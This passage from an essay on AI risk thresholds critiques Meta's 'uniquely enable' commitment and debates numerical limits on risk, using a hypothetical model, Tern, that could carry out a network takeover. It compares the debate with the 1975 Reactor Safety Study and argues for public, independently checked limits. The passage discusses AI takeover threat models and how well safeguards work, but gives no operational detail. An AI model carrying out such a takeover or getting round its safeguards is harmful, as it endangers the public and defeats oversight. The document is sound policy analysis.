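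Meta promised to stop developing a model if its safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios on Meta's list. Tern can carry out one of these, the network takeover. If a competitor already sold a model that could do the same, Tern would not uniquely enable the takeover, and the promise would not apply even if Tern's developer planned to publish the weights and add four percentage points to the risk. If two companies finished such models in the same week, each could claim that its model wasn't unique because of the other's. For less dangerous models, Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but didn't define "moderate".

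### False precision and hidden choices

Critics of numerical limits can point to Tern's nine cells. A limit of 0.5 points is more precise than the estimate it applies to, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer that wants to release its model can also look for an expert who will give a lower estimate. Replacing 16% with 4% changes the decision from refusal to release, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong.

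The nuclear industry has already had this argument. In 1975 the American regulator published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster stage by stage. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had singled out small leaks and human error as major sources of danger, while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Reviewers were right to criticise the study's totals, but its analysis of the individual stages could have helped regulators prevent the accident.

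The second objection is that setting a number makes a political choice look like a technical one. The people who depend on the water utility have no say in the half-point limit, as under the EU's Code. The Berkeley researchers add that tolerance differs between countries, since a rich country can repair damage that would be catastrophic in a poorer one.

But a company that describes acceptable risk in words is also deciding how much danger the public will bear, as when Anthropic calls a risk "very low" or OpenAI decides that it has "sufficiently" minimised one. SaferAI argues in its assessment that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders then can't easily see whether it is too high or has risen. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from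 cyberattacks and the damage doesn't increase, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove.

This reply fully answers the political objection but only part of the complaint about precision, because people may take a number as a sign that the risk has been measured, which they wouldn't do with a vague word. The best response is to publish the whole range and apply the limit near the top of it, as the stricter Berkeley test does for uplift.

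A legislature or regulator should set the limit on acceptable risk in public, because it is a judgement about other people's safety. The Berkeley researchers cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. The inputs to the risk estimate also need independent checking, or the developer will still control the result. Some workshop participants proposed that developers build the basic risk model and outside evaluators challenge it, and they warned against letting one organisation both advise and audit a developer. The government could organise the estimates as it does for terrorism insurance, the precedent that Carpenter cites.

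Such a system would be difficult for developers to satisfy. If a regulator applied the half-point limit to the highest of the three estimates, Tern's safeguards would have to stop about 97% of the added danger instead of 90%. The developer would also have to prove that they do, using tests that can barely distinguish 80% from 90%.
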